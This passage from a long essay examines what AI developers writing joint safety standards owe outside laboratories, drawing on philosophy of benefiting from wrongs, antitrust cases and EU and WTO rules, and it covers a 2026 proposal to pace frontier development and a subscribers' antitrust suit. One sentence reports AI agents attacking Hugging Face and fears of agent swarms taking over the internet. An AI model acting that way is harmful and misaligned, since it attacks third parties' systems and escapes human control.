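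The late joiner may have benefited unwillingly or unknowingly. Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, argues that even an involuntary benefit can create a duty to the victim. He adapts an example that Robert Fullinwider devised to show the opposite. Your neighbor leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, and the topiarist cuts your hedge instead. You come home and are delighted. You had meant to order the same peacock for the same price but forgot to post the letter. You are walking to the door with the cash when your neighbor knocks and explains what happened. Butt thinks you should give her the money.

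Butt argues that it would be inconsistent to condemn a wrong and then refuse to help undo it when helping would leave you no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. He reports that audiences divide sharply over the peacock, and he softens the claim for those who resist it. They may worry that the state will force people to pay for things they never ordered. The title of his article comes from David Hume, who objected to paying a tradesman for unrequested repairs to his house. But one can agree with Hume about the law and still blame someone who keeps the envelope. The neighbor also differs from the tradesman because she wasn't seeking business and lost her money through a trick.

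Goodin and Barry set a firmer rule but limit how much is owed. Suppose you discover at 50 that your late father bribed an official to get you into Harvard, and that the applicant you displaced has had a miserable life. You can't give back the education, but you should give up the cash value of what it did for you. You needn't compensate the applicant for any loss beyond that. If the wrongdoer is gone and some of the loss remains uncompensated, the public could cover it, since the cost to each taxpayer would be small.

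In the invented regime, suppose the developers that arranged the head start have gone bankrupt, and a late joiner has innocently gained $300,000 from it. The late joiner should give the $300,000 to the laboratory, and the public or the laboratory itself would bear the remaining $900,000 of the $1.2 million loss. If late joiners had instead gained $1.8 million in total, Butt would have them pay only until the laboratory had recovered its $1.2 million. Goodin and Barry would have them give up the other $600,000 too, because they think it wrong to keep such gains even when the victim no longer needs them. That money might go toward preventing similar wrongs.

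In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens argue that benefiting from a wrong is never enough by itself to create a duty to the victim. The beneficiary owes something only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. They imagine two people who take refuge from a terrorist bombing in a café, get talking, and later make a fortune together. The fortune results from the bombing but does not count as a gain from it, and the two owe the victims nothing special. Keeping a benefit can sustain the harm when you hold a stolen car, or when an institution gives you an advantage that violates other people's claims on the institution. For example, if a law firm's practices hold women back, the men it promotes may owe the women a remedy, even though no particular woman could claim a particular job.

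The law firm is the closest parallel to the head start, since the small laboratory couldn't claim any particular customer either. But the women work for the firm and plainly have a claim to fair treatment by it. The laboratory has no such relationship with the consortium, so it has no such claim if fairness binds only those who share in a scheme. Cornell's view helps the laboratory because it doesn't require a prior claim on anyone. The laboratory need only show that the members caused its loss by conduct they can't justify to the public.

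### When nobody has done wrong

These arguments about beneficiaries all start from misconduct, such as a bribe or a swapped note. The members will say that a decent safety regime involves none. Without the head start, the laboratory would still be $500,000 worse off than if there were no regime, but it could not identify any wrong.

Goodin and Barry more or less concede this. They would be much more relaxed about letting you keep the benefits if Harvard had admitted you through a clerical error. They also think most of us feel less need to compensate people for accidents than for wrongs. As evidence, they note that many jurisdictions compensate victims of crime, but New Zealand is the only one they know of with a public scheme for victims of accidents.

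Butt goes further and suggests that we may also have reason to give up benefits that come from other people's bad luck, or from harm that someone caused in blameless ignorance, as with some early greenhouse gas emissions. If we regret that people suffer such losses through no fault of their own, it is awkward to see nothing wrong with keeping what we gained from them. He admits that this would need a different argument from the one about wrongs and that the reasons would be weaker. They seem too weak to support a demand for $500,000. Members who knowingly adopt a costly rule for good reasons can foresee the cost and decide what to do about it, unlike people who emitted carbon dioxide before anyone understood the climate. So it makes more sense to ask what members should do for those who will bear the cost than whether they later profited from somebody's bad luck.

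### Collective due care

Aaron James, an American philosopher, asks that question about international trade. Free trade can make a country richer while ruining some of its people, even if everybody behaves honestly. Barry (2014), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, describes the principle of collective due care that James proposed in his book *Fairness in Practice* (2012). Trading nations must protect people against the harms of trade, either with temporary barriers or with compensation and social insurance, well enough that no person's life prospects are worse than if their society had been closed to trade. Those who would gain from trade can fairly object to giving it up if nobody loses by it, but they can't insist on gains that make other people worse off.

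This is the most promising of the three routes for an outsider who can't prove any wrongdoing. It applies to AI only by analogy, because James writes about societies that rely on common markets, and his principle protects people rather than companies. In the invented regime, it would require the members to ensure that the laboratory's staff don't end up with worse prospects than they would have had without the regime. To prevent this, the members could exempt the laboratory from some of the tests or help to pay for them.

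The members might answer that nobody forced the laboratory to take the tests, just as no country has to join the World Trade Organization. But Cotton (2014), in a review of *Fairness in Practice*, argues that membership is voluntary only in a weak sense when countries have no sufficiently attractive alternative. A laboratory's choice to take the tests is voluntary only in the same weak sense when its main customers all ask for the members' results.

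One of Barry's two objections to due care is that nobody can apply it. To find out whether NAFTA, the trade agreement among Mexico, the United States and Canada, has harmed a Mexican corn farmer, James would compare the farmer's life with the one he would have had if Mexico had closed itself to trade, perhaps gradually, around the time he was born. In that case, Mexico might have been just or corrupt, the United States might have changed its immigration and aid policies, and smuggling might have flourished. Barry knows of no social scientist who thinks such comparisons are feasible.

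James acknowledges the difficulty but notes that economists already estimate the gains from opening markets. He adds that when in doubt, we should presume that people have suffered harm and are due compensation. Barry accepts that economists can roughly estimate how a policy compares with the situation before it, or with leaving things as they are, but he doesn't accept that this helps with an imaginary closed society. He thinks the presumption makes matters worse, because we would owe something to every group that we couldn't show to be better off, including groups that are doing very well.

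He also charges that the principle has implausible implications even if we know all the facts. Suppose the farmer lived decently before NAFTA, when Mexico was partly open to trade, and now struggles to make ends meet. In a closed Mexico, he would have been poorer still. Under due care, he has no complaint, though he seems to be exactly the sort of person who does. James has two further principles about sharing the gains from trade, but the farmer's fair share might not make up for his loss. Meanwhile, people who would have been rich in a closed Mexico and are merely comfortable now do have a complaint under due care. James answers that the privileged can't reasonably object to a setback that significantly benefits people who are worse off. Barry agrees, but says this answer comes from a wider theory of distributive justice rather than from due care, and he thinks James should have relied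 on that theory from the start.

Barry also wonders why trade should be treated differently from other policies. A new policy on schools or hospitals nearly always leaves someone worse off, and we don't usually let that person's complaint decide the matter. Some losses are even welcome, and Cotton gives the example of people whose wealth and power come from captive markets that trade opens up. An AI regime could cause similar losses. If a consultancy has been charging small developers $500,000 for a safety test and the members publish a better one for free, the consultancy's loss gives nobody a reason to compensate it.

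James also uses the closed society as the baseline for measuring the gains that trading countries are supposed to divide equally. Risse and Wollner, in *Critical notice of Aaron James*, doubt that it can serve this purpose. A defender could reply that gains have to be measured from some baseline, and that uncertainty about which one to use doesn't make the gains unreal. That seems right, but it supports having a baseline more than it supports choosing a society that has never existed. James could give up the closed society and still hold that those who gain from a scheme shouldn't do so at the losers' expense, but he would then need to say what counts as losing.

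### Worse off than what?

The members of the invented regime have an answer ready. If they had done nothing, they say, lawmakers would have stepped in with a law that cost the small laboratory $4 million and brought it the same $1.3 million in gains. The law would have left it $2.7 million down, so the regime has saved it $1 million. On the same facts, the laboratory says that it has lost $1.7 million. Both sums are correct, and other comparisons are possible too:

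| The regime compared with | Laboratory's net position in that situation | Effect of the regime on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No regime | $0 | $1.7 million worse |
| No regime, but the laboratory spends $1 million on careful testing of its own | −$1 million | $0.7 million worse |
| The same regime without the head start | −$0.5 million | $1.2 million worse |
| The $4 million law | −$2.7 million | $1 million better |

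James would probably compare the regime with having no regime, because he wants to know whether people are worse off than they would have been without the practice. If he insisted on a baseline as remote as a closed society, he would have to imagine an industry whose developers had never shared research or tools. The small laboratory might not exist in such an industry, and almost any regime would pass. But according to Barry, James also gives special weight to people becoming worse off than they were before, or than they would have been without the change in policy. Those comparisons fit the $1.7 million much better.

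Barry himself would consider all of these situations that are feasible, because he thinks we should judge an arrangement by how its distribution of benefits and burdens compares with that of every feasible alternative. He also allows that people's current position may deserve some weight. The law would then count in the members' favor, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the same regime without the head start is also feasible and treats the laboratory better. He also wouldn't assume that the laboratory must come out ahead. If its owners are rich and the tests mainly protect poor people, an egalitarian might gladly accept its loss.

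Butt, like Goodin and Barry, is concerned with repairing wrongs, so all three would compare the laboratory's position with what it would have been if the wrong hadn't happened. If the head start is the only wrong, that comparison gives $1.2 million. Cornell would reach the same figure, because he thinks a competitor's grievance is about the loss that the unjustifiable conduct caused. Meketa's conclusion is about the culpability of those who benefit and doesn't favor one figure over another. Risse and Wollner's doubts count against using a closed industry as the benchmark but don't rule out any of the four comparisons in the table.

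None of these authors lets the members compare the regime only with the law. The members prefer that comparison because a harsh enough imaginary law would make any regime look generous. To use it fairly, they would have to show that the law was likely. If the alternative to the regime was either the law or nothing, the laboratory's expected loss without the regime is $2.7 million multiplied by the probability of the law. This exceeds the $1.7 million it loses under the regime only if the law was at least 63 percent likely. At 25 percent, the expected loss is $675,000, and the regime leaves the laboratory about $1 million worse off.

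The members would also have to specify which law they are comparing the regime with. Barry's complaint that a closed Mexico could take many forms also applies to a law that nobody has drafted. Lawmakers might have been lenient with small firms. If the law had cost the laboratory only $1 million for the same gains, the laboratory would have been $300,000 ahead, and $2 million better off than under the regime. If the members had lobbied against such a law while writing their own rule, they could hardly claim credit for sparing the laboratory a harsher one.

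The comparison the laboratory favors also has a weakness, because it counts the freedom to sell untested models as something the members took away. If every developer owes the public careful testing, the laboratory should have been spending the $1 million anyway, and the regime has cost it $700,000. That seems the fairest measure of its overall loss, though it may be too high, because a laboratory with no chemists of its own might have had to spend more than $1 million to test carefully alone.

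### Avoiding the cost, paying for it or justifying it

The members' most obvious duty is to avoid imposing costs that serve no purpose. They could end the head start by publishing each version of the tests on the day they receive it. That would save the laboratory $1.2 million, and the members would lose little except an advantage they shouldn't have had. The laboratory would end up $500,000 better off, rather than $700,000 worse off, than if it had tested carefully on its own.

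Members can't avoid every cost this way. If some tests must stay secret because they would help a poisoner, outsiders will have to wait for an approved tester to run them, and will lose sales in the meantime. James, Cornell and Barry disagree about whether the members should compensate them. On James's principle, the benefits of a scheme don't excuse leaving people below the baseline, so the members should compensate them, perhaps by covering the tester's fee or letting small laboratories go first. On Cornell's account, outsiders aren't wronged when they lose sales because of a rule that the public has good reason to want. Barry would first want to know who bears the loss, because he would be more troubled by a laid-off technician than by a disappointed investor.

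James's answer is the more attractive one when the cost falls heavily on a few outsiders and the members could cover it from their gains. It is less attractive as a general rule, because members would also have to compensate the overpriced consultancy.

Even where members owe outsiders no money, they owe them a justification. They made the rule together, so they can't dismiss its effects as a competitor could. They would have to show that the tests catch dangerous models, that the delay is no longer than the tests require, and that nothing less burdensome for outsiders would work as well. Appealing to safety alone wouldn't be enough, because that would justify the head start too.

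The members also cannot always choose which of these duties to fulfill. Suppose they kept the head start and paid the laboratory $1.2 million every year. The laboratory would have no remaining complaint, but its customers would still get the new model late for no good reason.

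## The view that those who write the standards owe outsiders an open process

Suppose the members of the invented regime scrap the head start, so that the small laboratory ends up better off than if it had tested carefully on its own. By that measure it has lost nothing. But it first heard of the tests when its customers started asking for the results, and no member had checked whether they suited the kind of model it makes. On the third of the five positions, it still has a grievance, because people who write rules that others will have to follow owe those others notice, a hearing and access to the finished rules on fair terms, whether or not the rules leave them poorer.

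### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that it has no power to impose on anyone. But according to Justice Brennan's opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), many state and local governments enacted the code with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally wouldn't list a product that fell short of it, many insurers wouldn't cover a building that departed from it, and many contractors wouldn't use anything outside it. So even a manufacturer that stayed out of the association couldn't avoid the code.

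The White House signatories' minimum standards could spread in the same way, even if Congress never acts. Legislators who pass a bad rule must face the voters, but smaller developers can't vote out the signatories, several of which compete with them. Brennan repeated an old presumption that a government acts in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise, while a private party acts mainly for itself.

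The duty is strongest when those who write a standard compete with those they exclude and buyers have nowhere else to turn for a verdict. Brennan observed that firms that agree on a product standard also implicitly agree not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Influence alone can't create the duty. A magazine that tests dishwashers can ruin a manufacturer, and few people think it owes the manufacturer a hearing before it goes to print. The magazine doesn't sell dishwashers, and its readers can buy another magazine.

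### Notice and reasons

Harold Silver sold municipal bonds in Dallas, and in 1958 he set up a second firm to trade corporate securities outside the exchanges. Neither firm belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, but ten of its members gave the new firm private telephone wires to their trading departments so that it could get the latest prices instantly. In February 1959, the Exchange decided to have the wires removed, without warning Silver. He telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why. Officials told him repeatedly that the Exchange didn't disclose its reasons. According to his side, the new firm soon stopped operating and the older one shrank badly.

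In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court treated this as a group boycott, which antitrust law would have condemned outright in an ordinary industry. The Exchange's best defense was that Congress had, in 1934, given it the job of policing itself. The defense failed because the Exchange had neither told a protesting nonmember why it was harming him nor let him reply. The Exchange revealed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the justices saw no need to decide whether they were good.

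The arguments for a hearing apply just as well to a testing consortium. People make fewer unsupported accusations when they have to state their grounds, and an outsider can often correct one-sided information. The Exchange objected that openness would expose its informants to defamation suits. The US Supreme Court answered that the Exchange could limit the hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. A consortium could do the same if a laboratory disputed its result on a nerve-agent test, and discuss the test questions at the hearing without publishing them.

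A footnote in the opinion gives the best reason for not making the duty depend on a loss. The justices wrote that an inquiry after the fact can't reliably establish what would have happened if the victim had received a fair procedure. Suppose the members' test wrongly fails models of an unusual design. If the members had consulted the small laboratory, they might have repaired the test, dropped it or kept it anyway. Nobody can now say which they would have done, so the laboratory can't prove that consultation would have left it better off. If it had to prove a loss before it could complain, the members would benefit from not having consulted it.

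But *Silver* gives outsiders less legal protection than it seems to. The justices said antitrust law didn't itself require a hearing. By refusing one, the Exchange had only lost its justification for a boycott. This limit mattered after 1978, when a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without explanation, notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the members' prices but lost an annual rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year of membership. An appeals court relied on *Silver* to rule the expulsion automatically illegal.

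In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. No statute required the cooperative to police its industry, so *Silver* did not apply. Whether the cooperative held a hearing did not affect whether the expulsion was legal. To win without a full inquiry into the effects on competition, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or sole access to something that firms needed to compete.

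American antitrust law therefore gives a small laboratory no general right to a hearing before a testing consortium. The laboratory would have a better case if large customers bought only certified models and only the consortium's members could certify them. But the ruling covers only what courts can enforce and leaves open what is fair. Pacific had belonged to the cooperative for twenty years, and the other retailers could easily have told it why they were expelling it.

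### Biased tests and packed meetings

A hearing is of little use if the people who conduct it have already decided to exclude a competitor. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961), a maker of gas heaters claimed that this had happened to it. A trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. According to the complaint, the company's competitors influenced the tests, the association refused it the seal, and two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for its burners. The US Supreme Court held only that the trial court should not have dismissed the complaint, and did not find that anyone had rigged the tests.

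Brennan later cited the case in saying that firms face stricter scrutiny when they jointly enforce a standard than when they merely agree on one. Among the White House signatories, Nvidia makes chips and Google rents out computing power, and smaller developers need both. If the two agreed not to supply anyone who failed the common tests, which the accord doesn't commit them to do, they would be doing roughly what the complaint accused the gas distributors of.

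*Allied Tube* is even closer to what might happen in AI. In 1980, nearly all the tubing that carried electrical wires through buildings was steel. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic tubing and asked the fire association to approve it in the next edition of the code. One of the association's expert panels agreed, which left the decision to a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

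Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them. A jury later awarded the company $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that because governments were sure to adopt the code, it had really been lobbying, which is immune from antitrust suits. Seven of the nine justices disagreed. In their view, a standard-setting body needs safeguards to keep members with an economic stake from biasing its decisions, and an association without them can't excuse its members because they followed its rules. The justices decided only that Allied had no immunity, and set no general rules for when those who write a standard are liable.

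The jury also found that Allied acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. The concern had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Large developers could be in the same position with open-weight models. They may sincerely think such models are dangerous, have some evidence for it, and stand to make a lot of money if everyone else agrees. On the open-process view, they can present their evidence but shouldn't make the decision. The fire association approved plastic tubing for buildings of fewer than three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, a compromise that a vote organized by the steel industry was unlikely to produce.

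### The European and international rules

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more explicit about what standard-setters should do. A standard normally raises no problem under the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements if every competitor in the affected market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission accepts that a smaller group may sometimes need to start alone to make quick progress, provided that all competitors can get involved at the major milestones. A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the Commission will then look at its actual effects on competition.

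The guidelines treat sustainability standards separately. Competitors who agree on one, such as a limit on packaging waste, are unlikely to face objections if they meet six conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent and all interested competitors can take part.
2. The participants don't force the standard on firms that would rather stay out, whether directly or indirectly.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to do better.
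4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Firms that took no part can adopt the standard later on the same terms.
6. The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants together have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

AI safety doesn't obviously count as sustainability, but the problem is similar, because in both cases competitors agree to do something costly for everyone's benefit. The second and fifth conditions help firms outside the agreement the most.

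International trade law gives other countries a stake in how standards are written. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that a World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. In 2000, the agreement's committee adopted six principles for international standards bodies. These bodies should publish their plans and drafts and allow time for comments (transparency). They should admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination (openness) and favor no particular supplier, country or region (impartiality and consensus). Their standards should meet real needs and, where possible, specify how a product performs rather than how it is designed (effectiveness and relevance). They should also avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work (coherence)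 and help developing countries take part (the development dimension).

### A safety standard written by six developers

Suppose six large developers draft a standard with three rules. Every developer must run a common nerve-agent test before a release, keep an internal control team, and monitor its models afterward. Together, the court cases, the guidelines and the principles would ask the six to do the following:

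| What they owe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the project and publish a draft. The test questions can stay secret, but the risk they measure and the pass mark should be public. |
| A seat or a hearing | Let any affected developer take part, or at least comment at each major stage and get an answer with reasons. |
| Impartiality | Keep the six from deciding alone on rules that mainly burden their competitors, such as the one on monitoring. |
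| Freedom to stay out | Don't press customers or chip suppliers to refuse developers that haven't adopted the standard. |
| Fair access | Let outsiders take the test on the same day and terms as the six, including a firm that first asks in 2030. |
| Results over methods | Ask how safe a model is, not how many people work on the control team. |
| Consistency | Accept a test from another recognized body if it is just as good. |
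| Help with costs | Make it affordable for small laboratories and poor countries to take part. |

By this measure, the White House accord does well in leaving developers free to stay out, since it binds only those who signed it. But its four layers of control do not provide for published drafts, a comment period or a role for other developers. The six companies could still add all three before they finish their minimum standards.

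The monitoring rule shows why it matters whether a standard specifies methods or results. As drafted, it practically rules out open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how they are used. A rule that limited how much help a model may give a poisoner would let developers choose their own precautions, which could include monitoring users or removing dangerous chemistry from the training data. An open-weight model that still failed would at least be excluded because it was dangerous, rather than because of its developer's business model.

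Freedom to stay out of the regime is worth little if every hospital and bank requires the six developers' certificate. Letting outsiders influence the standard and take the test on equal terms then becomes more important.

### Slow committees, full seats and the price of attending

Open procedures take time. According to Roberts and Ziosi, standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take 18, 24 or 36 months. The White House signatories have about four months between signing the accord and the deadline for their minimum standards. Some experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further. Many newcomers couldn't attend consistently, and others who joined later reopened topics on which the group had nearly agreed.

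This objection is strong against requiring consensus but weak against publishing a draft. Developers that can write a standard in four months can spare three weeks for comments. If a new danger requires faster action, they can issue a temporary rule, explain it at once and revise it after hearing from others. In *Silver*, the US Supreme Court noted that the Exchange already guaranteed hearings to members it accused of breaking its rules, so the Exchange could hardly claim that hearing a nonmember would take too long.

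A more troubling objection is that large firms will dominate an open process anyway. The steel producers got into the meeting by buying memberships, which the open process allowed. Roberts and Ziosi heard that some big technology companies place experts on several national committees at once, which lets them influence several votes even though each country has only one. Other large developers hardly take part. Interviewees said that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent.

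Small firms also have trouble affording to take part. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the work. Eighty hours a week is two full-time jobs, and if each cost $200,000 a year, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million would spend 4 percent of it to keep up. Interviewees named small and medium-sized firms, civil society groups and people from the Global South as underrepresented for reasons like these.

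Roberts and Ziosi recommend better training and small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South. They also point to trials in Britain and the United States in which the wider public comments on drafts and organizers pass the comments to the committees. Some civil society groups doubt that anything short of full participation would give them real influence. They may be right about committees full of interested parties, but a laboratory needs a seat less if the people who decide have nothing to gain from excluding it. Brennan noted that many standard-setting bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition. A panel like that, if required to answer written comments, would probably do more for a ten-person laboratory than a vote at a meeting it can't afford to attend.

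Even a perfect process may not give outsiders what they want. Impartial experts could listen carefully to the small laboratory, explain why they disagree, and still adopt a test that bankrupts it. The laboratory would then have no grounds to complain about the process. If it still deserves help with its losses, the reason must be something like James's principle of collective due care.

### Settled questions for some, the frontier for others

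Roberts and Ziosi, of Oxford's Internet Institute and its Martin AI Governance Initiative, think traditional standard-setting bodies shouldn't try to keep up with the frontier. They interviewed 50 AI standards experts and used bias in language models as a case study. Bodies like ISO have strong reputations, careful procedures and broad international membership, but they are slow, and they are more comfortable with measurements than with moral disputes. They propose that these bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, which people already understand fairly well, mainly through standards for how organizations manage risk. Newer and faster partners, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues, including how to test the latest models.

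This is a sensible way to save time, and it might spare small developers from guessing which of several competing documents to follow. But it gives outsiders the most say over the decisions that affect them least. An ISO committee might spend two years on a rule that developers should test for chemical-weapons risks before a release. Meanwhile, a consortium would write the test and choose the pass mark, which determine whether a small laboratory's model can go on sale. The paper proposes wider participation in the traditional bodies, but not in their faster partners.

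The division also assumes that the detailed work is mostly technical, which the authors' own case study gives some reason to doubt. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to use a standard based on an American rule of thumb that detects discrimination by comparing different groups' success rates. Even a pass mark on a nerve-agent test, which looks more scientific, requires someone to decide how much extra risk of poisoning is acceptable in exchange for a better chemistry assistant. Testing experts have no special authority on that question, and a consortium of developers has an interest in the answer.

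Government institutes are better placed to make such choices than industry consortia because they answer to elected governments, though each answers only to its own. The traditional standards bodies could also set conditions for their partners. For example, ISO could refuse to refer to a consortium's test in a standard unless the consortium had published a draft, answered comments and let nonmembers take the test. Two of the newer groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links with the AI committees that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Outsiders would still be late to a fast-moving subject, but the consortium would have to answer their comments before its temporary test became a rule for everyone.

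### Where the law stops

The law of standards mostly protects competition. Silver, Pacific, Indian Head and the heater company had all lost business or said they had. A university that runs a free open-weight model on its own computers has no sales to lose. If a biased standard led developers to stop publishing such models, the university would find it hard to show the kind of injury that antitrust courts compensate, and the people whose records it keeps on site would find it even harder.

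The law also protects outsiders less once a standard becomes legislation. Indian Head won damages only for the harm the code did directly in the market, not for any harm that followed when governments enacted it. The justices added that the steel producers were free to lobby those governments together. If the six developers persuaded Congress to enact their minimum standards, smaller developers could take part in the debate, but they probably couldn't sue the six for losses the statute caused.

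People in other countries have even less standing. The European guidelines cover effects on competition in Europe. The WTO's principles apply to bodies that write international standards, and a group of six American companies may never claim to be one. Even if it did, only governments can bring disputes to the WTO. So a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital uses an American model can't appeal to any of these rules.

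The moral argument reaches somewhat further than the law, but it doesn't easily cover the nurse either. It started from the case of firms that have to obey a standard they didn't write. She doesn't have to obey the standard, but she has to live with whatever risks its writers decided to accept. So do millions of others, and no committee could hear them all individually. If someone should speak for her when six companies choose a pass mark, the obvious candidate is her government.

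## The view that rival firms should not agree safety terms among themselves

The fourth of the five positions holds that rival firms owe it to the public to compete, and that any common limit on their products should come from public law. The nurse in Nairobi depends on her government because she has no say over the companies that choose the pass mark. On this view, everyone else is in much the same situation, and a better procedure would not change that.

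Suppose six large developers agree to hold back every new model for three months of extra testing, and a small seventh laboratory complains that nobody consulted it. On the open-process view, the six should publish a draft, answer the laboratory's comments and offer it a seat. If they do all this and the laboratory joins, the procedure is much fairer, but customers are worse off than before, because the last company that might have sold them a newer model has also agreed to wait.

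People who hold this view may still think AI is dangerous. They can argue that a developer acting alone has to answer for its own decisions. If it is careless, customers can switch to a more careful rival, and people it harms can cite that rival's practices in court. Once all seven developers have settled on three months of testing, a hospital that wants six cannot find a developer that offers it, and each developer can say that it did what the others do. The agreed period may also be too short, because the developers know what each week of delay costs them, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an accident.

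The seven companies also have no authority to decide for everyone how long sick people should wait for a new drug so that others face a smaller risk of disaster. On this view, that is a choice for legislators, who answer to voters.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent much of 2026 asking for limits on his own industry. In June, he called for a law requiring tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

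In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which models improve, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but he didn't want to halt training.

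His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the one that troubles defenders of competition, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least make them possible. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*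 (Miller, 2026) describes it as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond sharing safety information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman's promise to admit evaluators does not commit OpenAI to delaying any release.

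### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they trace its beginnings to the July statement.

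The plaintiffs' central claim, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object if one company slows down for safety reasons, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they call an agreement among rivals a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

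These are all allegations, and the companies had not responded to them by 19 September. Cases like this often take months to reach a first ruling. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Four executives might praise the same essay on the same day because they had reached an understanding, or because each of them agreed with the essay.

No excluded laboratory is among the plaintiffs, which fits their theory that a slowdown harms subscribers. If four leading companies slow down, a fifth gains time to catch up and perhaps some impatient customers, while the subscribers lose. Suppose an agreement delays by six months an improvement worth $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. Each loses $30, which is hardly enough to justify contacting a lawyer, but together they lose $300 million, and a court would triple that to $900 million. A victory for the subscribers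 would do little for the small laboratory from the earlier examples, because it suffers from common tests and lost sales rather than from its rivals' slowness.

### Limits on products and exchanges of findings

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among these, because they work much like agreements to raise prices. If every baker in town agrees to bake less bread, the price of a loaf goes up even if they never discuss prices. Similarly, an agreement among all AI companies to delay their next models, or to make them less capable, would leave subscribers paying the same fee for a worse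 product.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models too. They investigate the danger, add precautions, and resume only once the models meet set safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on who makes a developer stop:

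| Version | Who makes a developer stop | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor with which each developer has a separate contract, whenever anyone's model fails | Uncertain, because the contracts together may work like a joint limit |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, by a contract with one another | High, because a court might condemn it per se |
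| Legal requirement | Lawmakers or regulators | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

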